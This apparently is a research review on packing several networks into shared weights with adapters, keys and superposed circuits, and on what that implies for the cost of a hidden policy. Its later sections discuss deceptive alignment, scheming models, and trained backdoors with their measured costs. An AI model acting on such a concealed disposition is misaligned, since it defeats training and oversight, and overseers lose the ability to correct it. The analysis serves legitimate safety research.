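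Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, a follow-up paper by the same researchers, reports that a single foreign adapter changes accuracy by an average of 0.22 points in absolute value. This figure still misses some effects, because an adapter that corrected fifty answers and spoiled fifty others would leave accuracy unchanged.

### The backbone as selector

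Adapters for the same task on different backbones have nearly orthogonal weights. Their average absolute cosine similarity is 0.0013, compared with about 0.0002 for random vectors of the same dimension. (The follow-up reports 0.0007 for the adapters without explaining the discrepancy.) Two training runs on the same backbone and task, from different random initializations, have an average cosine similarity of 0.424.

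Watanabe and colleagues propose that each backbone acts as a selector because it responds to a limited set of directions in weight space, which includes the direction of its own adapter but hardly any part of the others. In the idealised version, the outputs depend only on the component of the sum along the backbone's own adapter. If all the adapters are orthogonal, that component is exactly that adapter, and the other six have no effect.

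Orthogonality alone cannot produce this result. If the adapters have equal length, the six foreign ones together move the weights about 2.4 times as far as the backbone's own adapter does. The backbone stays accurate only if it is insensitive to those particular changes, and Kawamoto and colleagues state this insensitivity as a separate assumption.

Watanabe and colleagues also trained one common adapter on all seven backbones at once. It reached 89.34 percent at rank 16. At rank 112, the highest rank the sum can have, it reached 91.63 percent in a single run, more than the separate adapters. A backbone can therefore respond to directions other than that of its own adapter, and there are updates that work on several backbones but that separate training does not find. The researchers conclude that the weak response to foreign adapters may come partly from the backbones' selectivity and partly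 from the separate training.

The packing experiments support the same conclusion, because nearly orthogonal CLIP deltas lost much of their accuracy when they were simply added together. Those deltas all came from one pretrained model and probably shared many input patterns. A foreign adapter is tuned to the activations of another backbone, which probably represents the same image by different patterns. If so, the adapter's alignment with the inputs it receives would be close to chance. Separate pretraining would then have the same scrambling effect as a random key, although neither paper tests this directly.

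### A theorem about the overlap between adapters

The follow-up derives conditions under which the cosines should be small, starting from a symmetry of attention. Each attention head compares vectors called queries and keys by their dot products (these keys are unrelated to the storage keys). Reordering the entries of both kinds of vector in the same way, or flipping the same signs in both, leaves every dot product unchanged. A similar change to the head's values, the vectors it passes on, has no effect if the next weight matrix undoes it. The order and signs of the entries inside a head are therefore arbitrary, and there is no reason to expect two independently trained backbones to share them.

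The theorem makes two assumptions:

- Reordering or flipping a backbone's entries before training an adapter gives the same adapter as making the same change afterwards. This holds for the optimiser in these experiments under matched training conditions.
- Each backbone's order and signs are independent random draws, with every arrangement equally likely.

Each adapter then looks like a fixed adapter whose rows someone has shuffled and flipped at random within each head, so the cosine between two backbones' adapters averages zero. Its average square is at most

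the sum over all heads of (share of adapter i in the head) × (share of adapter j in the head) / (width of the head)

where "share" means the fraction of an adapter's squared length. The adapters change two matrices in each of 12 layers, and every matrix has 12 heads of width 64, which gives 288 blocks. If the changes are spread evenly, the average squared cosine is at most 1/(288 × 64), so a typical cosine is at most 0.0074.

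The real changes are less even, which raises this bound to about 0.010. A more exact version of the formula, which uses the learned adapters, predicts a typical cosine of 0.0011, and this matches what Kawamoto and colleagues measured. The random-arrangement model therefore describes these seven backbones well. It may not hold for two backbones that descend from the same checkpoint, because they can inherit the same order and signs.

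Two runs on one backbone share an arrangement, so the theorem does not limit their cosine. They also start with the same task gradient, and in a simplified model of training each run moves partly along it, which makes their average cosine positive.

The theorem covers only the geometry of the weights. Its random arrangement applies to each head's outputs, whereas the sign keys described earlier scramble a layer's inputs. The theorem therefore does not show that foreign adapters respond weakly to the activations they receive.

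### What the sum costs to store

An exact sum in low-rank form takes as much space as the separate adapters. For a 768 by 768 weight matrix, seven adapters of rank 16 take 172,032 numbers, while the full summed matrix takes 589,824. The sum's practical advantage is that every backbone can use the same file. Merging the sum into a backbone's weights also avoids extra computation when the model runs.

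Kawamoto and colleagues saved space by compressing each summed matrix. They used singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into components of rank 1, and kept only the largest components.

| Rank kept | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Up to 112 (exact sum) | 90.06% |
| 32 | 89.95% |
| 16 | 89.55% |
| 8 | 88.27% |
| 4 | 82.66% |
| 1 | 67.64% |

At rank 16, the compressed sum takes as much space as one adapter and serves all seven backbones, scoring 0.79 points lower than separate adapters. That leaves just over two components per matrix for each backbone, so a few directions seem to provide most of an adapter's benefit. Performance drops steeply at rank 4, where there are fewer components than backbones.

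### Detecting a known adapter in a sum

Foreign adapters barely affect accuracy, but anyone who has a copy of one can easily detect it by computing its cosine similarity with the sum. In a sum of seven orthogonal adapters of equal length, each adapter has a cosine of 1/√7, or about 0.38, with the sum. An adapter from another backbone that is not in the sum has a cosine close to zero.

Kawamoto and colleagues tested this on weighted sums of two, four or seven adapters after compressing them to rank 16. They measured the chance that a sum containing a given adapter scores higher than one without it; guessing would give 0.5. When they simply left the adapter out of the comparison sums, this chance was 1.0000.

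Replacing the adapter with another one trained on the same backbone and task made the test much harder, and the result fell to 0.779. With a threshold meant to give a 5 percent false alarm rate, the test detected only 52 percent of the sums that contained the adapter. Two other detectors each found 30 percent.

The cosine of 0.424 between adapters from different training runs on the same backbone and task explains most of the difficulty. If a sum contains the known adapter at a weight of 0.25 and one other adapter at a weight of 1, the known adapter has a cosine of about 0.24 with the sum. If the known adapter is replaced by one from another run on the same backbone and task, at a weight of 2, the cosine rises to about 0.38. The score therefore shows that an adapter for this backbone and task is present, but it cannot reliably identify the training run.

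Identifying the backbone is easier. The researchers compared each adapter of unknown origin with reference adapters from each backbone and chose the backbone with the highest average cosine similarity. This identified the right backbone for all 168 adapters, even when the references came only from other tasks. All these tests need reference adapters, so they do not show how to find a previously unseen component.

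### Why the backbone is not a switch

An adapted backbone uses the same weights for every image. Whatever the image contains, the backbone's own adapter helps process it, and the six foreign adapters have almost no effect. To use a different adapter, someone has to load the sum of the adapters into that adapter's backbone. The backbone therefore acts as a key that stays fixed while the network runs.

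All seven adapters in each sum perform the same task, so the experiment does not show one network holding several behaviours and switching between them. Two adapters trained for different tasks on the same backbone would both act on every input. In the earlier test with Flan-T5, a plain sum of eight such adapters kept only about a fifth of the improvement that separate adapters gave.

### Inferring the task from uncertain outputs

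Without a key, the system has to infer from the input which component to use. Wortsman and colleagues can infer which mask to use because a network usually gives more confident answers under the right mask than under a wrong one. They measure confidence by the entropy of the output, which is zero when a classifier puts all its probability on one class and highest when it spreads the probability evenly across classes.

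The method starts by mixing all k masks in equal parts. With W for the fixed random weights and M₁ to M_k for the masks, the network runs on

W ⊙ (α₁M₁ + α₂M₂ + … + α_kM_k), with every α equal to 1/k

The program then calculates how the entropy of the output would change if each α increased slightly. In the fastest version, it picks the mask whose increase in α would reduce the entropy most and runs the network again with that mask alone. A more careful version discards the worse half of the masks, mixes the rest and repeats the calculation, which takes about 8 rounds for 250 tasks and 12 for 2,500. Trying every mask separately would take 250 or 2,500 runs.

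Even the fastest version needs a run with the mixture, a gradient calculation and a second run. The gradient has one entry for each mask. In a fully connected network with a single image, calculating one entry takes about as much arithmetic as running the network once, so the total arithmetic still grows with the number of tasks. The saving is larger for groups of images, which can share one gradient, and for convolutional networks, which use each weight at many positions.

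The accuracy of the selection depends on giving the network extra outputs. Wortsman and colleagues used many more than the ten that digits require. Training under each mask lowers the unused outputs on that mask's own task. A wrong mask has not been trained to do this for the images at hand, so the unused outputs make the mismatch easier to detect. The next table shows results for 250 permuted versions of MNIST in a network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. It also includes BatchEnsemble, which rescales frozen weights for each task. A wrong choice of task counts as zero accuracy.

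| Method | Number of outputs | Images used to infer the task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks | 200 | 1 | 95.66% |
| Masks | 100 | 1 | 92.84% |
| Masks | 25 | 1 | 57.03% |
| BatchEnsemble | 500 | 1 | 55.74% |
| BatchEnsemble | 500 | 128 | 92.04% |

With 25 outputs, the program picks the wrong task for roughly 40 percent of the images. Replacing entropy with a measure that responds only to the unused outputs raises accuracy to 88 percent. BatchEnsemble reaches 92.32 percent when the task is supplied, so nearly all the accuracy it loses with a single image comes from picking the wrong task. Using a group of 128 images from one task to make the choice prevents most of these errors.

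Permuted MNIST is also a favourable case, because any two tasks look completely different to the network. On MNIST rotated in steps of 10 degrees, Wortsman and colleagues reached 96.13 percent accuracy using groups of 128 images and the version of the method that halves the candidates. They report that selection fails when a network is overconfident under the wrong mask, and that this limited the method on harder and less uniform problems.

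One experiment replaced the list of masks with a Hopfield network, a memory that settles into one of its stored patterns. A program started with the average of all the masks and adjusted it to move closer to a stored pattern and make the outputs more confident. The experiment used five tasks, each of which was to tell two digits apart. The search took about 30 steps, with a new group of images at each step, and accuracy was 97.43 percent.

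A separate program has to make each of these selections outside the network's ordinary run. It calculates the gradient, chooses the mask and starts the network again. Wortsman and colleagues tested the procedure on masks and BatchEnsemble but not on keyed storage. Someone could run a keyed network once with each key and take the most confident answer, but interference from the other models might make the answers look uncertain whether the key is right or wrong.

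### Small networks inside a larger one

A network can also contain the switch. Bushnaq and Mendel explored this in *Circuits in Superposition*, which examines how many small networks, or circuits, a larger network can run when the circuits have to share neurons. Its corrected sequel, *Circuits in Superposition 2*, considers T circuits with d neurons per layer inside a network with D neurons per layer, where the circuits together need more neurons per layer than the large network has (Td > D).

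The construction copies each circuit neuron onto several neurons of the large network. Two different circuits may share at most one neuron among the copies of any pair of their neurons. Averaging over the copies then limits the damage when one of them receives a signal from another circuit. From the second layer on, the weights of the large network are

W = E₁w₁U₁ + E₂w₂U₂ + … + E_T w_T U_T

where w₁ holds the weights of circuit 1, U₁ reads that circuit's values by averaging over the copies, and E₁ writes the results to the copies in the next layer.

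This has the same form as a sum of keyed weights, with the assignment of neurons in place of a key. The assignment does not have to be undone, because an active circuit's signals are already on its own neurons, and their position in effect selects the circuit. That circuit's weights receive the signals at full strength, while other circuits receive only what leaks through shared neurons.

This works only if the number of circuits active at once, z, is far below D/d. An inactive circuit must also have zeros on all its neurons and still output zero when a little noise reaches it. Later work on the same construction adds the condition that an active circuit must not amplify noise relative to its signal.

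Inactive circuits cause most of the error even so. Some of the signal from an active circuit leaks into them, their weights process it, and the result returns to the active circuit as noise one layer later. For this reason, the largest error appears only in the second layer. At layer l, its typical size relative to the signal is about

√( (l − 1) × z × T × d² / D² )

The error grows with the total number of circuits, T, because inactive circuits keep their weights. Without suppression, it would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) in each layer and soon exceed the signal. The construction relies on the ReLU's cut-off at zero, which blocks small errors in inactive circuits.

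Each circuit must also use only a small fraction of the neurons, because every connection that passes a signal also passes noise. *Compressed Computation* (2025), a toy-model study, similarly notes that such constructions generally rely on sparse weights to limit interference from irrelevant inputs.

In the worst case, the large network can hold at most roughly D²/(z²d²) circuits, ignoring logarithmic factors, where D is the width of the large network, d is the width of each circuit, and z is the number of circuits that can be active together. Doubling z therefore reduces the maximum to a quarter. The formula also implies that the circuits can't have more weights in total than the large network, so the construction saves neurons but not weights. It can hold many narrow circuits but only about one as wide as the large network, whereas keyed storage adds together full-width networks, with noise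 as a result.

Extra layers can remove some of the error. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows that a network of width D with error-correction layers can imitate a circuit of width about D¹·⁵ that computes with true and false values, again ignoring logarithmic factors, even if the circuit is very deep. Because each value must be either true or false, the extra layers can push a slightly wrong number back to the nearer of the two. Continuous values can't be corrected this way because the nearby numbers could also be valid.

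### A test with 557 circuits

*Rotations in Superposition* tests the construction on a network with 1,000 neurons per layer, whose weights were set by hand to hold 557 circuits of four neurons each. Each circuit neuron is copied onto six of the network's neurons. If the circuits did not share neurons, the network would have room for 250 circuits.

Each circuit rotates a pair of numbers by its own angle in every layer, but only if its switch is on. The switch is a number α that should be 1 for an active circuit and 0 for an inactive one. Each layer recalculates it as

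ReLU(2α − 0.5) − ReLU(2α − 1.5)

This switch gives 0 for any α below 0.25 and 1 for any α above 0.75, so small errors disappear. It takes up two of the circuit's four neurons. It is needed because a plain rotation passes on even the smallest input, so it would never block noise. Selecting a circuit doesn't require running the network a second time, but in this case it doubles the size of every circuit.

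The circuits worked for only a few layers. As a baseline, the researchers used the error from always guessing the average output. With one active circuit, the average error stayed below this baseline for the first four of five rotations, and with two or three active circuits for the first three. The worst cases were less encouraging:

- With one active circuit, all 557 circuits beat the baseline for two rotations.
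- With two active circuits, all of them did so for only one.
- With three active circuits, at least one circuit failed at the first rotation.

The researchers' formula for these circuits predicts a typical error of about 9 percent of the signal after the second rotation when one circuit is active, and about 38 percent when two are. The measured errors matched the formula while they were small, but then grew faster than predicted. Once the error in an inactive switch exceeds 0.25, the switch starts to turn on. Its circuit then activates neurons that should be silent. These neurons let through more noise and turn on more switches.

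One of the researchers says in the discussion below the post that the theory works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For a network of width 1,000 and circuits of width four, this allows 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. If the same limit held at width 10,000, 25,000 circuits would fit, compared with 2,500 without sharing. Sharing neurons may therefore help only in networks much wider than the one tested.

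Trained networks may not fully use this possibility. One of the researchers reports very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 Small into independent parts. The split rarely gave more parts than there are neurons in a layer, which suggests that language models store many facts in shared, fairly general circuits instead of thousands of independent ones.

The test also doesn't cover how a network decides which circuit to use. The input already contains the correct value of every switch, and the layers only have to preserve it. A trained network would have to calculate these values from its input, which would require more neurons and introduce more errors. A reader of the post points out that language models seem to learn such switches, citing work by Ferrando and colleagues on features that indicate whether a model recognises a name and control whether it looks up facts about the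 named entity.

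## What the results imply about the cost of an inactive policy

Some AI safety researchers argue that training disfavours a model with a hidden disposition, because the disposition uses capacity or computation that could improve the model's performance. Keyed storage may answer this argument, because if dozens of models can share one set of weights with little loss, one unused policy should take up almost none of either. How far this answer holds depends on whether the argument is about capacity or computation.

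### The capacity argument and the speed argument

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) describe deceptive alignment, in which a trained network could pursue a goal of its own and behave well during training only to avoid modification. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines a closely related case, the schemer, which performs well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 percent for a goal-directed model somewhat above human level, trained with standard methods.

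According to the capacity argument, weights that serve only an unused policy are wasted, because a network of fixed size can represent only functions of limited complexity. Hubinger and colleagues expect training to "squeeze out" as much performance as it can from that capacity, which favours compressed policies. Carlsmith similarly argues that an algorithm that needs fewer parameters probably gets more reward, because it leaves the rest free for other purposes.

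But both works also describe a way in which capacity favours the hidden goal. Carlsmith discusses a toy analysis by Hubinger that splits a model's complexity into three parts:

complexity = world model + optimisation procedure + goal

The analysis assumes that an honest model and a schemer differ only in their goals. Almost any long-term goal could motivate scheming, so training can select a very simple one, while an honest model needs a goal close to the intended one.

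Carlsmith accepts this advantage but estimates that it is tiny. Suppose 1 percent of a trillion-parameter model represents 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, a millionth of the model. But a schemer also needs the concept of honesty to appear honest, so it can do without only part of the "pointer" that turns an existing concept into a goal. With 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, a pointer takes about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, that is one twenty-billionth of the model.

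The simplicity argument has other weaknesses. Carlsmith notes that a schemer's extra reasoning may need its own parameters, which the toy analysis leaves out. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* disputes an idea behind the simplicity argument, that schemers are likely because many different goals could produce them.

The speed argument concerns the extra reasoning a schemer has to do. It has to work out that performing well in training serves its goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act differently. If it also undermines its developers in the meantime, it has to plan that too. Hubinger and colleagues make the same argument for deceptive alignment: with a fixed amount of computation, time spent looking for opportunities to act differently is time not spent on the task. They add that this overhead may be small compared with the computation a complex task requires.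 Training may also fail to remove this overhead if no small change to the weights improves performance.

Carlsmith compares the two effects for a network that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the network takes ten steps to decide to perform well and only then starts useful work, the decision uses about 0.1 percent of the computation. The simpler goal saves at most 0.0001 percent of the parameters. Carlsmith therefore expects the lost speed to outweigh the gain in simplicity, but warns that the estimate may not hold for networks that can do the extra reasoning in parallel or store its conclusion.

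*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* compares three programs. The first pursues a good approximation of the intended goal. The second adds a check for whether it is in training, and switches to a different goal if it is not. The check makes it slightly longer and slower than the first, so it does worse on both measures, "albeit barely". The third stores only a simple goal of its own and works out on every run why it should perform well. It is shorter than the first but slower, so which of the two training favors depends on how it weighs length against speed.

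A commenter objects that real networks may not separate goals from the machinery used to pursue them. The reply is that this strengthens the case against deception, because a goal made of many built-in heuristics takes up much more space. Keyed storage could matter here because it appears to let a network hold even a complete second set of behaviours in little extra space.

Hubinger objects to relying on speed because selecting the fastest model that fits the data may give poor results. Test error often peaks when a network is just large enough to fit its training data and falls again in larger networks. According to Carlsmith, Rohin Shah has replied that current models do not fit their training data. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* records a different rebuttal, that systems which learn how to learn may be both simpler and faster than the alternatives at a large enough scale.

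### Storage: one extra policy in a wide layer

Suppose a layer with 4,096 inputs holds two complete policies of equal size under independent random sign keys. One policy is active, and the other costs it something only through interference. With K = 2 and M = 4,096, the signal-to-noise formula gives

Mη² / (K − 1) = 4,096η²

At an alignment of 0.1, the ratio is 41, so the noise is typically 1/√41, or about 16 percent, of the correct output. At 0.3, the ratio is 369 and the noise is about 5 percent. The last column of the table assumes that the inactive policy is a small change to the weights, a twentieth as long as the active policy's weights, which reduces the noise by a factor of 20.

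| Alignment η | Noise from a complete second policy | Noise from a small change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 0.16% |
| 0.3 | 5.2% | 0.26% |
| 0.1 | 15.6% | 0.78% |
| 1/64 (chance level) | 100% | 5% |

Depth hardly changes these figures in the simplified model without non-linearities. At an alignment of 0.1, the error settles at 16.0 percent after many layers, compared with 15.6 percent after one.

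A classifier may give the same answers despite an error of 16 percent, but language models are more sensitive to error during training. Their loss depends on the probability they give to each next token (a word or part of a word), so noise can raise the loss even when the most likely token stays the same. Storing a second complete policy therefore harms performance in a way that accuracy tests can miss.

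These numbers are also calculations, and none of the packing experiments tested two complete language models under keys. Packing failed with seven or eight complete models, and the good results came from small deltas. Under the earlier assumption of Gaussian noise, storing two complete policies would still limit each retrieved weight to about half a bit of information. If the active policy needs more than that, the second one can't be stored in this form.

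### The key is small, but the switch may not be

A sign key for this layer has 4,096 bits. The layer has 4,096² (about 16.8 million) weights. At 16 bits per weight, the key needs a negligible amount of storage, 1/65,536 as much as the weights.

A network that applies the key itself, without an outside program, would need extra parts, because an ordinary layer of fixed weights cannot flip its inputs' signs in one situation and leave them unchanged in another.

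In one possible construction, the active policy has no key, and the inactive policy's key flips the signs of half of the inputs, as a random sign key does on average. Each of these 2,048 inputs gets an extra ReLU neuron, which outputs zero when a switch signal is off and the input's value when it is on. Subtracting twice the neuron's output from the input therefore flips the input's sign only when the signal is on. This works if the inputs are never negative and have a known maximum.

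Each extra neuron needs only a few non-zero weights, but a standard fully connected network stores all 8,192 of its weights (4,096 for inputs and 4,096 for outputs), including the zeros. The 2,048 extra neurons therefore take up 16.8 million weights, as many as the layer itself, so storing the second policy separately would take no more space.

Better designs could reduce this overhead. Several layers might share the same flipped inputs, and some architectures already multiply one signal by another. Still, the 4,096 bits count only the information in the key, and a network that had to switch policies by itself would also need machinery to apply the key. The hand-built network with 557 circuits had a similar overhead, because its switches took up half the neurons in every circuit.

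### Recognition and computation

A network has to recognise when to switch, which takes training as well as weights. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes conditional behaviours that researchers trained into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about seven billion parameters. Ordinary instructions made up 90 percent of the training examples. About 5 percent showed the behaviour under its condition, and another 5 percent showed similar situations in which the model should respond normally, to teach it where the behaviour should stop. The researchers also had to adjust the amount of training for each behaviour until it appeared reliably.

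Recognition can take few weights if the condition is something the network already detects for other reasons. A single neuron that reads such a feature has 4,096 weights in a layer of this width. Recognising that training has ended, or that a plan would succeed, takes much more. Carlsmith expects this to be hard for models only somewhat above human level if developers watch them closely and test them with false opportunities. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model which acts on its own goal too early, by mistake, is still under pressure from training to change that goal.

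Keyed storage supports the inference most clearly for computation. Retrieving and running one model takes one matrix multiplication and 4,096 sign changes, however many other models the matrix contains, so an inactive policy stored this way adds no computation of its own. The recognition step must still run on every input, because there is no way to tell in advance which inputs will meet the condition.

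How much this slows a network depends on its design. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* notes that networks usually run for a fixed number of layers, so a network that does less reasoning does not finish earlier. In such a network, recognition takes up neurons that could do something else, and it uses extra layers only if the useful work depends on its result.

A schemer also differs from a stored but unused model in that much of what makes it a schemer is active throughout training. It performs well because it has reasoned that doing so serves its goal, and only its eventual change of behaviour is inactive. Keyed storage could allow the unused behaviour to take up few resources, but it would not reduce the resources needed for the reasoning. Those may be modest, and the reasoning need not appear in written form. In a later post about experiments on such behaviour,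 Carlsmith mentions initial evidence that schemer-like reasoning may sometimes happen within a single pass through the network.

### Upkeep while other behaviour is trained

Training on other behaviour gradually degrades an inactive policy, as happened in the long sequences of MNIST tasks. A wide layer slows this down when the keys are independent. At width 4,096 and alignment 0.1, if training moves a neuron's stored weights by a distance equal to the length of the inactive policy's weights, it adds noise of only about 16 percent to that policy's output.

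If interference from the inactive policy raises the active policy's loss at all, training on the active policy pushes the weights to remove that interference. This does not always require deleting the inactive policy, because only the part of its scrambled weights that responds to the active policy's inputs causes interference. If those inputs span d of the layer's M dimensions, that part makes up about d/M of the squared length of the inactive weights.

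If the active inputs use 410 of the layer's 4,096 dimensions, training could cancel all the interference by removing about 10 percent of the inactive policy's squared length. The policy's output would then be about 10 percent weaker and slightly noisier. If the active inputs use all 4,096 dimensions, cancelling all the interference removes the whole inactive policy. How long an inactive policy lasts therefore depends on how many of the layer's dimensions the active inputs use.

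Weight decay, a common technique that shrinks all weights a little at every step, can also erode an inactive policy. Training restores only the weights that the active policy needs. With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, both ordinary values for language models, unused weights shrink to 37 percent of their original length after 100,000 steps and to practically nothing after a million. Weight decay also tends to favour solutions with short weight vectors. Storing a second, unrelated policy of equal length doubles the squared length of the stored weights, while storing a change a twentieth as long adds only 0.25 percent.

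Hubinger and colleagues expect deceptive alignment to develop differently. Once a model cooperates fully with training, its private goal hardly affects its outputs, so training does little to change it. They say the goal may "crystallize", changing only through random drift or any pressure towards speed or simplicity. Carlsmith suggests the model's goal might instead "float around", as long as each new goal still motivates good performance. The model could then remain disposed to scheme even as its goal changed.

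Saving computation therefore partly trades off against being maintained by training. A component that never affects the outputs can use almost no computation, but training does nothing to maintain it. Reasoning that helps produce good performance uses computation all the time, and training maintains it because it contributes to that performance.

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger describes how training might replace one component with another. Early in training, a model relies on rough stand-ins for the intended goal. A new circuit then forms that uses the model's knowledge of what the training process rewards. Because this circuit performs better, training gradually gives it more influence, and the old stand-ins "die out". In the talk, this process leads to a model that works out the intended goal and sincerely pursues it. This account suggests that gradient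 descent does not preserve components just because the network would have room for them.

### Would gradient descent find such an arrangement?

Researchers designed and supplied the keys in all these experiments. No experiment has shown gradient descent producing such an arrangement by itself.

Hubinger and colleagues give a general reason to doubt that training would store a second policy under its own key. They call a learned algorithm reachable if training can get to it through a series of small changes, nearly all of which improve performance. Components that are useful only in combination are hard to reach this way. A key is useless without a second policy stored under it, and that policy is useless until the network can retrieve it. If the second policy never earns reward, none of the steps toward building this arrangement improves performance. Training might still produce the parts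 for other reasons, but then how few resources the finished arrangement needs would not explain why it arose.

Gradient descent learns to limit interference in simpler settings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies small networks that represent many features with few neurons. Features that occur together often end up at right angles to each other, which keeps them from interfering. This is evidence that useful separation is possible without designed keys. But the result concerns individual features, and training separated them because both affected the loss at the same time. An inactive policy never runs at the same time as the active one, so the training loss penalizes interference with the active policy but not damage to the inactive one.

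The tested networks also had spare capacity, because their tasks were easy or needed only small changes to a pretrained model. A network that uses nearly all its capacity for its main task would have higher d and lower η for many of its neurons. A second policy would interfere with it more, and removing that policy would help more.

It is uncertain whether training would respond to a small loss. Carlsmith says that other influences, such as when developers stop training, could easily outweigh differences such as 0.1 percent of computation or 0.0001 percent of parameters, and calls this tolerance "slack". If there is a lot of slack, small losses or savings do little to change how likely a hidden disposition is, and the answer would depend on other considerations. For example, *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* lowers its estimate of the probability of scheming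 from about 25 to about 15 percent for the first AI systems able to speed up alignment research tenfold. This is partly due to a belief that pretraining will continue to shape how models reason, which has nothing to do with storage.

### A hidden policy that shares the visible one's abilities

The most important objection in the other direction is that a hidden policy does not have to be a second model. A model that answers honestly in one situation and dishonestly in another can use the same grammar, factual knowledge and planning in both. It needs extra weights only to recognise the situation and change its behaviour.

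For a sense of scale, a rank-16 update to a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix takes 131,072 numbers, or 0.8 percent of the matrix, and a rank-1 update takes 8,192, or 0.05 percent. LoRA adapters of similar rank can change a model's behaviour considerably, as with the image classifiers. Carlsmith's estimate of 50 parameters for a pointer to a goal is far lower, but it leaves out everything needed to recognise the right moment and act on the goal.

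Sharing abilities and keyed storage reduce the extra capacity a hidden policy needs in different ways. Independent keys save no capacity on what two models have in common, since even identical networks interfere with each other. To share an ability, both policies have to use the same weights in the same form. The argument that a hidden policy needs little extra capacity is therefore stronger without superposition than with it. At most, keyed storage shows that the parts the policies cannot share might also fit into weights already in use.

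When a hidden policy shares abilities with the visible behaviour, training on the visible behaviour maintains those abilities for both. But the same training can also change how the shared abilities connect to the hidden behaviour. The hidden policy lacks the scrambling that protects an unused model stored under its own key.

### Measured costs in language models

Researchers can measure how an inactive policy affects a model's performance more directly by studying conditional behaviours trained into language models than by making calculations about keys. Much of this work comes from computer security, where a behaviour activated by a particular trigger is called a backdoor. In an early example, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues found that conditional behaviours could survive later safety training. More recent papers report how such behaviours affect ordinary performance when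 their conditions are absent.

*BadEngram* (2026) tested a language model with a separate memory component on 100 short factual questions. *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) used LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which produces text by filling in masked words, and compared it with the same model after ordinary fine-tuning. Another language model judged the answers. *bi-GRPO* (2025) gives results for two models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects.

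| Source and test | Without the conditional behaviour | With it |
|---|---|---|
| *BadEngram*, factual questions | 87.0% | 84.0% |
| *Backdooring Masked Diffusion Language Models*, answers rated at least 4 out of 5 | 85.31% | 82.03% |
| *bi-GRPO*, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MMLU | 74.1% | 73.6% |
| *bi-GRPO*, Llama-2-7B-Chat on MMLU | 47.2% | 47.1% |

All four differences are losses, but none is large. With only 100 questions, two equally good models would typically differ by about 5 points by chance, if their answers were independent. Detecting a real loss of 1 point with reasonable confidence would take roughly 10,000 questions. MMLU has about 14,000, so chance differences of half a point are common there too. The drop of 3.3 points in the second row is the clearest sign of a real loss, and the average rating also fell slightly, from 4.43 to 4.36.

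Other results are consistent with an inactive policy having little effect on ordinary performance. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), small models answered about 88 percent of ordinary questions correctly with or without the conditional behaviour. In *Backdoor4Good* (2026), models learned to respond to preset conditions for harmless purposes, such as controlling access or adapting their style. The behaviours appeared in 97 percent of the intended cases on average, and scores on three tests of truthfulness, conversation and language understanding changed only marginally.

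These measurements cover storage, recognition and computation together, which makes them more relevant than the keyed experiments. But the behaviours were mostly simple, such as agreeing with a false suggestion, and the researchers rewarded them during training. So the figures show how much of a model's resources such a behaviour uses once training has produced it. They do not show whether training would produce one without a reward, or what resources a model would need to keep a long-term goal and reason about it on every input.

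A drop in performance too small to detect with a benchmark of a few thousand questions could still influence the weights, because training adds up small effects over billions of tokens. A more sensitive test would compare the loss on a very large set of ordinary text between models trained with and without the behaviour.

Some evidence suggests that these behaviours share weights with useful abilities. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) applied CROW, a defence that adjusts a model's weights to remove a conditional behaviour. For some training methods, this also reduced the model's general usefulness. The paper's explanation is that the training that installed the behaviour had also improved useful abilities, so removing the behaviour weakened them. An imprecise removal method could have the same effect even if the weights were separate. But if the paper's explanation is right,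 sharing weights reduced the extra capacity needed to store the behaviour and also made it harder to remove without harming useful abilities.
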